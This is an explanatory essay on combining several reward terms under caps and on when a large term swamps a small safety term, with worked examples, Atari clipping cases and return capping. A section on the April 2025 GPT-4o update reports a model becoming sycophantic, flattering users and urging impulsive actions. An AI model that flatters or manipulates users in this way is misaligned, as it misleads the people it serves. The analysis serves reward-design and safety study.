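# Combining several reward terms under caps, and whether caps protect small terms from being swamped

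## What does it mean for one reward term to swamp another?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Designers usually want several things from an agent. A cleaning robot should clean the floor without breaking the vase, and a chatbot should answer correctly, safely and at a readable length. Designers usually score each of these separately, as a *reward term*, and combine the terms into one number. Philosophers who think several goods, such as pleasure and achievement, make a life go well face much the same problem when they ask which of two lives is better overall.

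When one reward term can grow much larger than the others, it can determine every decision regardless of their values. The large term then *swamps* the smaller ones. A designer can include a safety term in the score and still unintentionally get an agent that behaves as though that term were missing. A common remedy is to cap each term, but whether this works depends on the kind of cap and the kind of swamping it has to prevent.

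### The weighted sum

The usual way to combine reward terms is to multiply each by a number, its *weight*, and add the results. With a task term t, a safety term s, and weights a and b, the score is a × t + b × s. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls this method linear scalarisation, defines it with positive weights that sum to 1, and describes it as a natural fit when every term converts easily into money. The British government's manual *Multi-criteria analysis* teaches officials to compare public projects with the same formula. According to *SAW* (2026), the standard practice in training language models is to set the weights in advance and keep them fixed.

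Besides being simple, a weighted sum has theoretical and empirical support. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if any single reward function can replace a set of several, some weighted sum of them can too. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, propose a rival method, but they also cite evidence that a well-tuned weighted sum often matches more elaborate methods. That performance depends on good tuning, yet designers mostly find their weights by trial and error, and *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) warns that small adjustments can change an agent's behaviour drastically.

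*Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reward from utility. The environment supplies a list of rewards, one for each objective, and a separate *utility function* turns the list into a single score that reflects what the user wants. The simplest utility function is a weighted sum. Capping a term replaces that sum with a different utility function. The agent may achieve as much as before, but anything it achieves beyond the cap no longer adds to the score.

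The *range* of a term is the distance between its highest and lowest values, and ranges differ a good deal in real training setups. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to call software tools, using a format term of 0 or 1 and a correctness term from −3 to 3. At equal weights, correctness can move the total six times as far as format can. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a reward with a safety term from 0 to 3 and a format term from 0 to 2, minus a penalty for long turns. The penalty starts at 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn and grows by 1 for every further 400, so at 1,600 tokens it equals the whole range of the safety term. Few turns may get that long, but the formula sets no upper limit on the penalty, so it can outgrow the other terms.

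### Capped and diminishing are different properties

A *cap* is an upper limit on what a term can contribute. Under a *hard cap*, the contribution rises in a straight line until it reaches the limit, then stays there. A *saturating function* approaches its cap gradually, with each further unit adding less. *Diminishing returns* means only that each further unit adds less than the last, so the total can still grow without limit. The following figures compare a hard cap at 50, the saturating function 50x/(x + 50), and 10 log₁₀(x).

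| Raw amount x | Hard cap | Saturating function | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 33.3 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 47.6 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | just under 50 | 60 |

Of the three functions, the logarithm gives the lowest value at x = 1,000, but it has no upper bound and exceeds the other two once x passes 100,000. The hard cap is bounded, but it has no diminishing returns below 50, so the forty-ninth unit counts as much as the first.

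The distinction goes back to a puzzle about gambling that Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713. In the standard version, a player flips a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every flip. Each possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expected winnings, so the expectation is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two solutions that the mathematician Gabriel Cramér offered in a 1728 letter. One was a hard cap, since he wrote that money beyond 10 or 20 million coins would give him no more pleasure. The other was to value money by its square root, which makes the game worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli proposed using the logarithm ten years later.

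All three answers resolve the original game, but only the hard cap also resolves versions with faster-growing prizes. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that prizes can rise fast enough to offset diminishing returns. If the player values money by its base-2 logarithm, let the prize after n flips be 2 to the power 2ⁿ. The player then values that prize at 2ⁿ, and the game's expected value is infinite again. If utility is bounded, no schedule of prizes can make the expected value infinite. Similarly, taking the logarithm of a large reward term slows its growth, but if the term can grow without limit, its logarithm will eventually exceed any bounded term.

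A single family of curves can include both capped and uncapped ones. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) uses one from economics, (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where γ controls how sharply the curve bends. Every positive γ gives diminishing returns. At γ = ½ the curve is Cramér's square root, doubled and shifted, and at γ = 1 it is the logarithm; neither has an upper limit. At γ = 2 the formula becomes 1 − 1/x, which never reaches 1. A designer who raises γ from 1 to 2 may only mean to strengthen the diminishing returns, but the change also caps the term.

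### Ten units of effort

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between the task and safety, and each unit of effort yields one unit of result. If t is the task result and s is the safety result, then t + s = 10. Let the score be 10t + s. Substituting 10 − t for s gives 10 + 9t, so each unit of effort moved from safety to the task adds 9 points, however little effort is left on safety. The agent therefore puts all its effort into the task, which scores 100, while an even split scores 55.

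With a weight of w on the task, the score is 10 + (w − 1)t, which rises with t whenever w is above 1. The agent therefore puts all its effort into the task whether the weight is 1.01, 10 or a million. At exactly 1 it is indifferent between all divisions, and at 0.99 it puts everything into safety. No weight makes it prefer an equal split, or even one unit for safety and nine for the task. This makes tuning frustrating, because changing the weight has no effect unless it reaches or crosses 1. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports something similar in a small test, where agents trained on a weighted sum quickly settled on a single action.

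The result depends on both terms being linear in effort. A cap on the task term would make that term nonlinear, and past the cap, the next unit of effort would add more reward if it went to safety.

Weights also mean little without the units of the terms they multiply. Say a designer wants safety to count three times as much as the task and writes the score as t + 3s, with both terms in hours of useful work. All the effort goes to safety. Then a colleague starts logging the task in minutes. The weights haven't changed, but the score in the old units is now 60t + 3s, and all the effort goes to the task. *Multi-criteria analysis* illustrates this with thermometers, where a change of one degree Celsius is nine-fifths as large as a change of one degree Fahrenheit.

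Abdolmaleki and colleagues at DeepMind tested this with an agent that chose among three actions, each rewarded on two objectives. The agent took the action best for the first objective when the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the action best for the second when they were 0.1 and 0.9, and the remaining action when they were equal. When the researchers multiplied all rewards for the first objective by 20, the agent took that objective's best action under all three settings. It did so even when the weights favoured the second objective nine to one, because 0.1 times 20 is 2, which exceeds 0.9. In a simulated running task, the researchers instead multiplied the penalty on the runner's movements by 10, and agents trained on a weighted sum no longer achieved high task reward, which shows that a side term can also swamp the main task.

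### Choices, effort and learning

Swamping can happen in a single choice, in how a system divides its effort, or in the signal it learns from. Each can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In a single choice between fixed options, a small term can outweigh a large one only if its weighted difference between the options is larger. Suppose the score is 10t + s, where t is the task term and s is a safety term that runs from 0 to 1. Any task difference of more than 0.1 then decides the choice, regardless of safety. If two options tie on the task, the safety term decides between them, even if its weight is tiny. Whether a term gets swamped therefore depends on the options available. *Multi-criteria analysis* concludes from this that safety may properly receive a lower weight than maintenance costs if all the options are about equally safe and their costs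 vary widely.

Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives an example of scaling that leads to the wrong choice. A buyer compares three cars that cost between $15,900 and $16,100, and gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. If the buyer scales every attribute so that the worst car scores 0 and the best scores 10, the cheapest car wins with 7 points and the most expensive gets 3, although the most expensive costs only $200 more and is the best of the three in everything else. If the buyer adjusts the weights to reflect the actual ranges, the most expensive car wins by about 8.2 to 1.8. People are bad at making this adjustment. On an index where 1 means a full adjustment for range and 0 means none, two of the studies Monat collects found averages of 0.34.

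With language models, the options are candidate answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can give a dangerously harmful answer the same total as one that is acceptable on both harm and helpfulness, because good scores on other terms offset the very bad score on harm.

How an agent divides its effort depends less on each term's range than on how much reward the next unit of effort would add. A safety term with an enormous range gets no effort if every unit spent on it earns less than a unit spent on the task. A term with a small range can still get some if the first units spent on it add enough. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort. The first unit spent on safety adds 20 points and later ones add none, while each unit spent on the task adds 10. The agent will spend one unit on safety and nine on the task, even though the task can contribute up to 100 points and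 safety at most 20.

The common methods for training language models sample several responses to a prompt, score them, and shift the model towards those that scored above the average. The difference between a response's score and the average is its *advantage*. A term affects the advantage only as far as the sampled responses differ on it. If all of them are equally unsafe, the safety term cancels out, whatever its weight. Giving terms equal ranges doesn't guarantee that none will dominate. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), on training a model to answer questions from documents in another language, uses three main terms that all run from 0 to 1, but still halves the weight of the term for using the right language, to keep it from dominating early training. Liu and colleagues found that when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often concentrates on it regardless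 of the weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

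OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on May 2. The company trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and it wrote that these signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

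OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the few users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this a mistake. It published neither the reward weights nor any measure of how much influence the primary signal had lost, so we don't know whether the new signal was large or whether a small one was enough to change the model's behaviour.

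## When does a cap on the large term protect the small one?

A designer who caps every term gets a score of the form w₁f₁(x₁) + w₂f₂(x₂) + … + wₙfₙ(xₙ). Each x is a raw amount of something, such as tasks completed, each w is a weight, and each f is a function that stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. Without the minimum, avoiding a very bad task result could still outweigh everything else. For example, the function 1 − e^(−x), where e is about 2.718, never rises above 1 but is already about −147 at x = −5.

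How an agent divides its effort depends on how steeply each function is still rising. If the agent instead picks one of several fixed options, its choice depends on the total amount each function can rise.

### Dividing effort

The *marginal return* on effort is the extra reward, per unit of effort, from a little more effort. If safety's marginal return is 3 and the task's is 2, the agent can raise its score by moving a little effort from the task to safety. So if marginal returns don't rise as effort grows, they are equal at the best split, unless one use gets no effort because even its first bit would return less than the other's last.

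Military and industrial planners have long faced this problem. Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, formulated mathematically how to divide limited effort between two related tasks. Analysts planning a search often assumed that the chance of finding the object follows the curve 1 − e^(−t), where t is the effort spent. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, derived a rule for the best division that doesn't need this assumption. Tada (多田), in *探索努力の配分に関する考察 (II)*, derives equal marginal returns for any curve that rises from 0 to 1 with a steadily falling slope. He explains intuitively that someone who has searched one box for a long time without success begins to suspect that the object is in another, and the best plan is to move on at that point.

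Return to the agent with 10 units of effort, a task weight of 10 and a linear safety term with a weight of 1. Safety's marginal return is always 1, so the agent works on the task until the task's marginal return has dropped to 1, and whatever effort remains goes to safety. In the plain weighted sum the task's return never drops, and safety gets nothing. Other task functions give different results:

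- With a hard cap at t = 4, each of the first four units returns 10 and the fifth returns nothing. Safety gets 6 units.
- With 1 − e^(−t), the marginal return is 10e^(−t), which equals 1 at t = ln 10, or about 2.30. Safety gets 7.70.
- With t/(1 + t), the marginal return is 10/(1 + t)², which equals 1 at t = √10 − 1, or about 2.16. Safety gets 7.84.
- With ln(1 + t), which has no upper limit, the marginal return is 10/(1 + t), which equals 1 only at t = 9. Safety gets 1.

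The cap only partly explains why the small term is protected, as raising the task weight to 1,000 shows.

| Task function | Upper limit | Safety's share at weight 10 | Safety's share at weight 1,000 | Weight at which safety's share reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at t = 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | never |
| 1 − e^(−t) | 1 | 7.70 | 3.09 | about 22,000 |
| t/(1 + t) | 1 | 7.84 | 0 | 121 |
| ln(1 + t) | none | 1 | 0 | 11 |

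The two saturating functions have the same cap and gave almost the same split at weight 10, but at weight 1,000 the exponential leaves safety about three units and t/(1 + t) leaves it none, because they flatten at different rates. When the weight grows a hundredfold, the slope has to fall a hundred times further before the agent turns to safety. For the exponential, that takes 4.6 more units of effort, wherever it starts. For t/(1 + t), 1 + t has to grow tenfold, and for the logarithm it has to grow a hundredfold. At weight 1,000, t/(1 + t) would absorb 30.6 units before its marginal return fell to 1, and the agent has only 10.

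With 100 units, the same function at the same weight would leave 69.4 for safety. Even the uncapped logarithm, at weight 10, would leave 91. With only 2 units, every function in the table leaves nothing for safety at weight 10, even the hard cap, because the agent runs out of effort before it reaches the cap. Safety gets some effort exactly when the task's marginal return, with the whole budget spent on the task, is lower than the return on the first bit of effort spent on safety. A cap makes that more likely, but it's neither necessary nor sufficient.

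### A larger weight and a richer task

A task term can also grow because each unit of effort yields more. The general form in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (2021), by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, can represent this with a factor c that multiplies the raw amount x before the function f transforms it, giving f(cx). The agent then adds up the results. Increasing c brings the agent close to the cap sooner but doesn't raise the cap, as a larger weight outside the function would.

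An upper limit on the task term makes a large difference to how much effort is left for safety when the task becomes more productive. If the task contributes 10(1 − e^(−ct)), the best amount of task effort is ln(10c)/c. At c = 1 this is 2.30 units, as before. At c = 100, when the task is a hundred times as productive, it is only 0.07, which leaves 9.93 units for safety. With 10 ln(1 + ct), which has no upper limit, the best amount is 10 − 1/c. This rises from 9 units to 9.99 over the same range, leaving only 0.01 for safety.

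*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) reports a similar contrast. Agents in a tiny grid world had to keep up supplies of food and drink and could also collect gold. One agent valued every supply by a bounded exponential function. Another used ln(1 + x) for positive amounts and the exponential for negative ones. The researchers repeatedly doubled the gold reward, from 0.1 per step to 1.6. At 1.6, the logarithmic agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, and the bounded agent spent 40.

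The bounded agent's visits to the gold peaked when the reward was between 0.2 and 0.4 and then declined. The ten-unit example follows the same pattern: task effort is zero while c is 0.1 or less, peaks at about 3.7 units near c = 0.27, and then falls. Smith and colleagues count the logarithmic agent's interest in gold as an advantage, since it collected far more gold and slightly less food and drink. That's fair if gold is worth having, but if the gold reward were a scoring mistake, the bounded agent's indifference would be better.

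In a separate test, Smith and colleagues multiplied the task reward by factors from 0.01 to 100 in four small tasks where the agent could cause side effects, such as leaving doors open or breaking bottles. They judged the results by a score that accounted for the damage and that the agents never saw. In the task with doors, an agent trained on the plain sum scored 43 when the task reward was small but 25 at the original scale and above. The logarithmic agent scored 43 at every scale. In the task with breakable bottles, it scored 36 at every scale, while the plain-sum agent's score fell to 16 at the largest scale.

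The logarithmic agent did less well on the other two tasks. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way without jamming it into a corner, and the logarithmic agent scored about 3 at the larger scales. Another method scored 40 by giving safety *strict priority* up to a threshold, so no gain on the task could make up for a loss of safety below that threshold. In the last task, where agents could pick dropped bottles up again, the logarithmic agent scored 33 at the largest scale and the plain sum scored nearly 44.

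The logarithm alone didn't produce the good results either, because the same agent also magnified losses. Its functions turn a task value of 50 into 3.9 and a value of 5,000 into 8.5. A safety loss of 1.6 units cancels the first and a loss of 2.3 units cancels the second, so a hundredfold increase in the task value made little difference to how much safety the agent would give up.

### The Inada conditions

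The functions compared so far flatten the large term. The *Inada conditions*, from economics, also constrain how a term behaves when there is very little of it. They require that more is always better, that returns diminish, and that the marginal value approaches zero as the amount grows without limit and infinity as the amount approaches zero. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who trained a language model with a reward inspired by these conditions, use bread as an example. A person with endless bread gains nothing from another piece, while a starving person gains an enormous amount from the first.

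The Inada condition that the slope approaches zero as the quantity grows is weaker than a cap. In *Interior Optima and the Inada Conditions* (2007), Aliprantis, Camera and Ruscitti show that any function with an upper limit and a falling slope must meet it. If the slope stayed above some positive number, the function would rise by at least that much with every unit and eventually pass the limit. The logarithm meets this condition but has no upper limit. The function √x/(1 + √x) has an upper limit and meets all the Inada conditions.

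The conditions add the requirement that the marginal return be infinite at zero. If the safety term meets it, no finite weight on the task can match the return on the first bit of effort on safety, so safety always gets some effort. Aliprantis and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an economy that divides each period's output between consumption and saving, where the best plan never puts everything into one of them. None of the saturating functions in the table has this property, because each has a slope of 1 at zero. The small term needs the property, and giving it to the task term would not help.

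However, the amount spent on safety can be very small. If the score is 10t + √s, the agent spends 0.0025 units of its 10-unit budget on safety. If the task term is also a square root, so that the score is 10√t + √s and both terms meet the conditions, the agent spends 0.099 units on safety. With a task weight of 1,000, that drops to 0.00001. Knowing that the amount will be above zero doesn't help a designer who needs at least 2 units spent on safety.

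Maura-Rivero and colleagues designed a reward without the infinite slope. It follows a flattening curve above a chosen threshold and a straight line below it. In their best version, the line was twice as steep as the original reward. They used this design for harmlessness and kept the helpfulness reward linear, so a large enough gain in helpfulness could still offset any given amount of harm.

### Choosing between fixed options

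Suppose one option keeps safety intact and another loses an amount D of it, measured after the safety function has done its bending. The unsafe option can make up for the loss only with gains on the other terms, and the most it can gain on each is that term's weight times its range. The safe option therefore wins against every possible rival if

(safety weight) × D > the sum, over all other terms, of weight × range.

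If the left side is smaller and the terms can vary freely, gains elsewhere outweigh the loss for some pair of options. This *range condition* is much harder to meet than the condition for dividing effort. The exponential task function with a weight of 1,000 left about three units of effort for safety. In a choice between fixed options, the same score would favor giving up all ten units of safety for a gain of 2% of the task's range, since 2% of 1,000 is 20, which is more than ten.

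A cap can easily be too high to help. Suppose safety runs from 0 to 1 with a weight of 30, so losing all of it subtracts 30 points. If the designer caps the task reward at 50 points, an option that adds 40 points of task reward and destroys safety still scores 10 points higher than one that does neither. With a cap of 20, it scores lower. Even then, the task reward can outweigh smaller losses, because giving up half of the safety term subtracts 15 points and the task can add up to 20. Under this cap, only losses of more than two-thirds of the safety term outweigh every possible task gain.

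Now the designer adds a term for brevity and one for style, each with a modest cap of 8 points, and leaves the task and safety terms unchanged. With brevity added, the terms other than safety can total 28 points, so the caps protect only against losses above 93% of the safety term. With style added too, they can total 36, and the caps no longer protect against any loss. In a system with dozens of reward terms, nobody may notice which addition ended the protection.

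*Boolean lexicographic optimization* (Marques-Silva, Argelich and colleagues, 2011) uses the same condition for a class of problems where a program must satisfy as many weighted requirements as it can. In one example, one requirement has weight 9, two have weight 3 and two have weight 1. The four smaller ones add up to 8, so the program never gives up the first requirement for them. In another example, protection holds for the most important term but fails at the next level down. The weights are 8, 2 and 1, with two requirements at weight 2 and three at weight 1. A requirement of weight 8 is safe because everything below it adds up to 7, but a requirement of weight 2 isn't, because the three smallest add up to 3.

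Their work also shows how to avoid setting a weight higher than necessary. In a third example, the top weight is 12 and the weights of the requirements below it sum to 14. But if at most three of the four middle requirements can hold at once, the lower ones can contribute only 11, so 12 is enough. Similarly, a designer who knows that an answer can't be both very short and very thorough can use the highest total the two terms can reach together instead of the sum of their separate ranges. Marques-Silva and colleagues found such priority-like weights in most of the standard competition problems they examined. Some proofs that an agent will accept correction from its operators also rely on a *weight gap*, a difference between weights so large that a weighted sum acts like strict priority.

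A cap can also stop protecting small terms when the designer rescales the large one. Designers commonly scale each term to run from 0 to 1 and then choose weights by importance. Suppose the task has a weight of 50 on such a scale, and its raw amount stops counting at 50 units. Worried about swamping, the designer lowers the cap to 20 units and rescales so that 20 now counts as 1. The task can still contribute 50 points, and each unit below the cap is now worth 2.5 points instead of 1, so the agent has more incentive to work on the task until it reaches the cap. To keep each unit worth 1 point, the designer would have to lower the weight to 20. People tend to make such changes too small, and Fischer (1995) found that when people directly stated how important each attribute was, they didn't adjust their weights for the range at all.

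### Risky options

A score can meet the range condition by a wide margin and still permit risky actions. Suppose a safety violation subtracts 100 points and all the other terms together range over 10. An agent that maximises its expected score will never take an action that is certain to cause a violation. But outcomes are often uncertain, and a probability p of a violation lowers the expected score by only 100p. The agent will therefore accept a risk of up to 10% to gain the full 10 points, and up to 1% to gain 1 point.

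Ten such decisions, each with an independent risk close to 10%, would produce at least one violation about 65% of the time.

Capping the other terms limits the risk of a violation that the agent will accept. The highest acceptable risk is those terms' total weighted range divided by the penalty for a violation, so halving the range halves the risk. Without a cap, a large enough gain would justify even a certain violation. But no finite penalty brings the acceptable risk to zero, and keeping it small requires a very large penalty. To stop the agent from accepting more than one chance in a million, the designer would have to set the penalty at 10 million points. Gurobi, a company that makes optimisation software, advises users against weights above a million because they can cause numerical errors. It also warns that a term whose weight is below a millionth may have practically no effect on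 the result.

The same problem arises when several terms must be ranked in strict priority. If each term runs from 0 to 10 and losing one point on a term must outweigh everything ranked below it, the weights must be roughly 1, 11, 121, 1,331 and so on, with the seventh weight exceeding a million.

### When is it right to add the terms at all?

All these calculations depend on the score being a sum. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975), a book manuscript, is a main source for *multiattribute utility theory*, the study of what someone's preferences must be like for a particular formula to represent them.

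A person's preferences among gambles can be represented by a sum of separate terms exactly when they satisfy *additive independence*, meaning that they depend only on the separate chances of each result and not on which results occur together. Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example with health and wealth. Being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, healthy but poor 2, wealthy but ill 1, and ill and poor 0. One gamble makes all four outcomes equally likely. Another gives an even chance of having both or neither. Each offers a 50% chance of health and a 50% chance of wealth, but the first is worth 2 on average and the second 2.5. No sum of a health function and a wealth function can represent these preferences, because it would give both gambles the same average value.

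The same test applies to reward terms. Suppose one chatbot's answers are accurate and safe half the time, and inaccurate and unsafe the other half. Another's are accurate and unsafe half the time, and inaccurate and safe the other half. Any sum of an accuracy term and a safety term gives the two chatbots the same average reward, whatever the weights and caps. Most people would not rate them equally if the question were how to make a poison, since accurate instructions are the dangerous ones. Capping each term separately can't fix this, because the capped terms are still added together.

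A weaker condition leads to a slightly richer formula. One attribute is *utility independent* of another if preferences among gambles on the first stay the same at every level of the second. Health and wealth meet this condition in the example, since health is always better than illness and wealth always better than poverty. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, reports that if two attributes are each utility independent of the other, the formula must be either a sum or a sum with a product added:

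u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k·k₁k₂u₁u₂.

u, u₁ and u₂ all run from 0 to 1. The product term disappears if k₁ and k₂ add up to 1. Dividing the values in the example by 5 gives 0.4 for health alone and 0.2 for wealth alone. The remaining 0.4 comes only from having both.

If most of the value comes from the product of the terms, a cap may not be needed to keep the large term from taking most of the effort. Suppose the score is w × t × s, with 10 units of effort to divide between t and s. The best split is five and five for every positive w, because the weight multiplies the whole score. The product gives less protection in a choice between fixed options. An option with t = 1,000 and s = 0.1 scores 100w and beats one with t = 50 and s = 1, which scores 50w. Only a complete loss of safety (s = 0) can never be worthwhile, because the score is then zero.

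People who applied the theory checked which formula fitted before using it. In one study Keeney describes, researchers asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge how safe a landing would be for different cloud heights, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers used a formula with interactions, which needed eight constants and a separate curve for each factor, and found that its predictions agreed satisfactorily with the pilots' choices in forty pairs of situations. Keeney also checked utility independence with a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital and had to weigh running short against letting blood expire.

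Designers may also base caps and curves on people's judgments. They might ask an expert how much each extra unit of task success matters, draw a flattening curve from the answers, do the same for safety, and add the two. The expert's answers describe strength of preference as well as which outcome is better. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to published applications that justify an additive formula by showing that rankings on some attributes don't depend on the others, but leave out the assumptions about strength of preference. Adding curves drawn this way requires that one more unit of task success matter equally at every level of safety, which independent rankings don't show.

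## Does it matter where the cap is placed?

The calculations so far treated each term as a single total, but an agent in training receives several terms at every step. An *episode* (one complete run of the task, such as a game) can last thousands of steps, and training takes many episodes. A designer can apply a cap at any of these levels, and a cap that protects a small term at one level can erase it at another.

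### The term or the total

Suppose an agent earns a task score of 5 and incurs a penalty of 0.5. If the designer adds the two and clips the total to between −1 and 1, the agent gets 1. It would also get 1 without the penalty, so the penalty has no effect. If the designer instead clips each term to that range before adding them, the task contributes 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5, and the agent gets 0.5.

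| Task score | Penalty | Add, then clip | Clip, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | −1 | 0 |

When the designer clips the total at 1, every point of task score above 1 offsets a point of penalty. At a task score of 5 the agent can incur 4 points of penalty without losing any reward, and at 10 it can incur 9. An agent that gets better at the task can therefore do more damage without losing reward, while an agent that scores only 0.8 still loses the full 0.5.

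Clipping each term separately also has a weakness, shown in the last row. A penalty of 50 counts the same as a penalty of 1, so full success on the task cancels it and the agent scores 0, the same as if it had done nothing. The designer can prevent this by giving the penalty a wider limit than the task reward. Theories of welfare that cap goods and bads face a similar choice between joint and separate caps.

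A shared cap also causes problems for *shaping rewards*, small extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. If the total has a cap of 10 and the agent picks up 4 points of shaping reward, the task can add only 6. Vamplew and colleagues warn that shaping rewards which are harmless in a plain sum may change which behaviour is best once a nonlinear function applies to the total. They suggest designers may have to treat shaping as a separate objective.

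### Reward clipping in Atari games

DeepMind's early game-playing agents are the best-known case of clipping a total. For *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), researchers trained agents on seven Atari games, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. Larger rewards produce larger learning updates, so clipping made it easier to use one learning rate for games with very different scores. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023), the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The DeepMind researchers warned in the 2013 paper that clipping could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

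Clipping changed what agents learned. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports that an agent trained on clipped rewards pursued ghosts no more than pellets. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, while knocking down pins one by one earns 1 each time. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that an agent trained on the clipped rewards learned to avoid strikes and spares.

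Agents trained on clipped rewards nevertheless tended to score well. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the design of many Atari games, where collecting many rewards of any size is a good strategy. The Atari experiments in *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clip training rewards to −1, 0 or 1 and report the unclipped scores.

Van Hasselt and colleagues developed a method called PopArt to make the clip unnecessary. The agent's network learns to predict how much reward will follow each action. PopArt tracks the running average and spread of the amounts to predict, then subtracts the average and divides by the spread, so the network always learns from numbers of similar size. Whenever the average or spread changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to compensate, so existing predictions stay the same. The rescaled amounts are also guaranteed to stay within a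 limit, between −100 and 100 at one setting, so a sudden huge reward can't produce an arbitrarily large error signal. But this limit applies only to the learning signal and doesn't change the relative value of rewards, so a ghost worth 1,600 points is still worth as much as 64 pellets.

PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of 57 games. The median difference in score was 0.4% in its favour and the mean was 34%, because scores rose greatly in a few games and fell a lot in others. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents optimising for only the next dozen or so seconds.

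PopArt adjusts for differences in reward scale between games, but it doesn't protect a small term within a single game's reward. If the total reward already combines a task score of 5 with a penalty of 0.5, rescaling the total leaves the penalty at a tenth of the task score.

### The step or the episode

If each step's reward is capped at 1, the *return* (the sum of rewards over an episode) can still reach 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode, which is enough to outweigh a one-off penalty of 50 for breaking a rule. Even if breaking the rule raises the reward only from 0.9 to 1 on every step, the agent gains 100 points, twice the penalty.

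Most agents discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. A per-step cap of 1 then limits the discounted return to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Raising γ to make an agent more far-sighted therefore also raises this limit, and a penalty that used to outweigh the capped reward may no longer do so.

A per-step cap can also shrink a penalty that comes all at once. In the Atari game Skiing, as *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) describes it, the player loses a little reward at every step for the time that passes, and a near-optimal run takes about 500 steps. Each missed gate adds five seconds, but the game applies the penalty for all missed gates at the finish. With clipping, that final penalty is at most 1 point, whether the player missed one gate or all of them, and the paper concludes that agents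 can't learn the game this way. Removing the clip was not enough for a standard agent, which scored −29,751, far below the average human's −4,337. An agent that also used the paper's new learning method scored −3,697.

To cap a whole episode, the designer can keep a running total and pay the agent only for the part of each reward that still fits under the cap. Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, use the formula

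adjusted reward = min(Rₜ, C) − min(Rₜ₋₁, C),

where C is the cap and Rₜ is everything the agent has earned up to step t. With a cap of 10, an agent that has earned 8 and then earns 5 more gets 2, and further earnings bring nothing. The adjusted rewards add up to exactly the capped return.

This formula has the same problem as the shared cap if the running total includes penalties. Suppose the total is 15 and the agent incurs a penalty of 3. The total falls to 12, which is still above the cap, so the adjusted reward is 0 and the penalty has no effect. If the running total includes only task reward and the designer subtracts the penalty separately, the agent loses 3.

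Clipping the reward at each step can even remove an existing limit on the episode's total reward. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train language models on tasks such as online shopping and household chores. They score progress from 0 to 1 and reward each step by the change in that score. Without clipping or discounting, the rewards add up to the final progress, so an agent gains nothing by undoing its work and repeating it. But in most of their setups, they clip each change to between −0.3 and 0.3.

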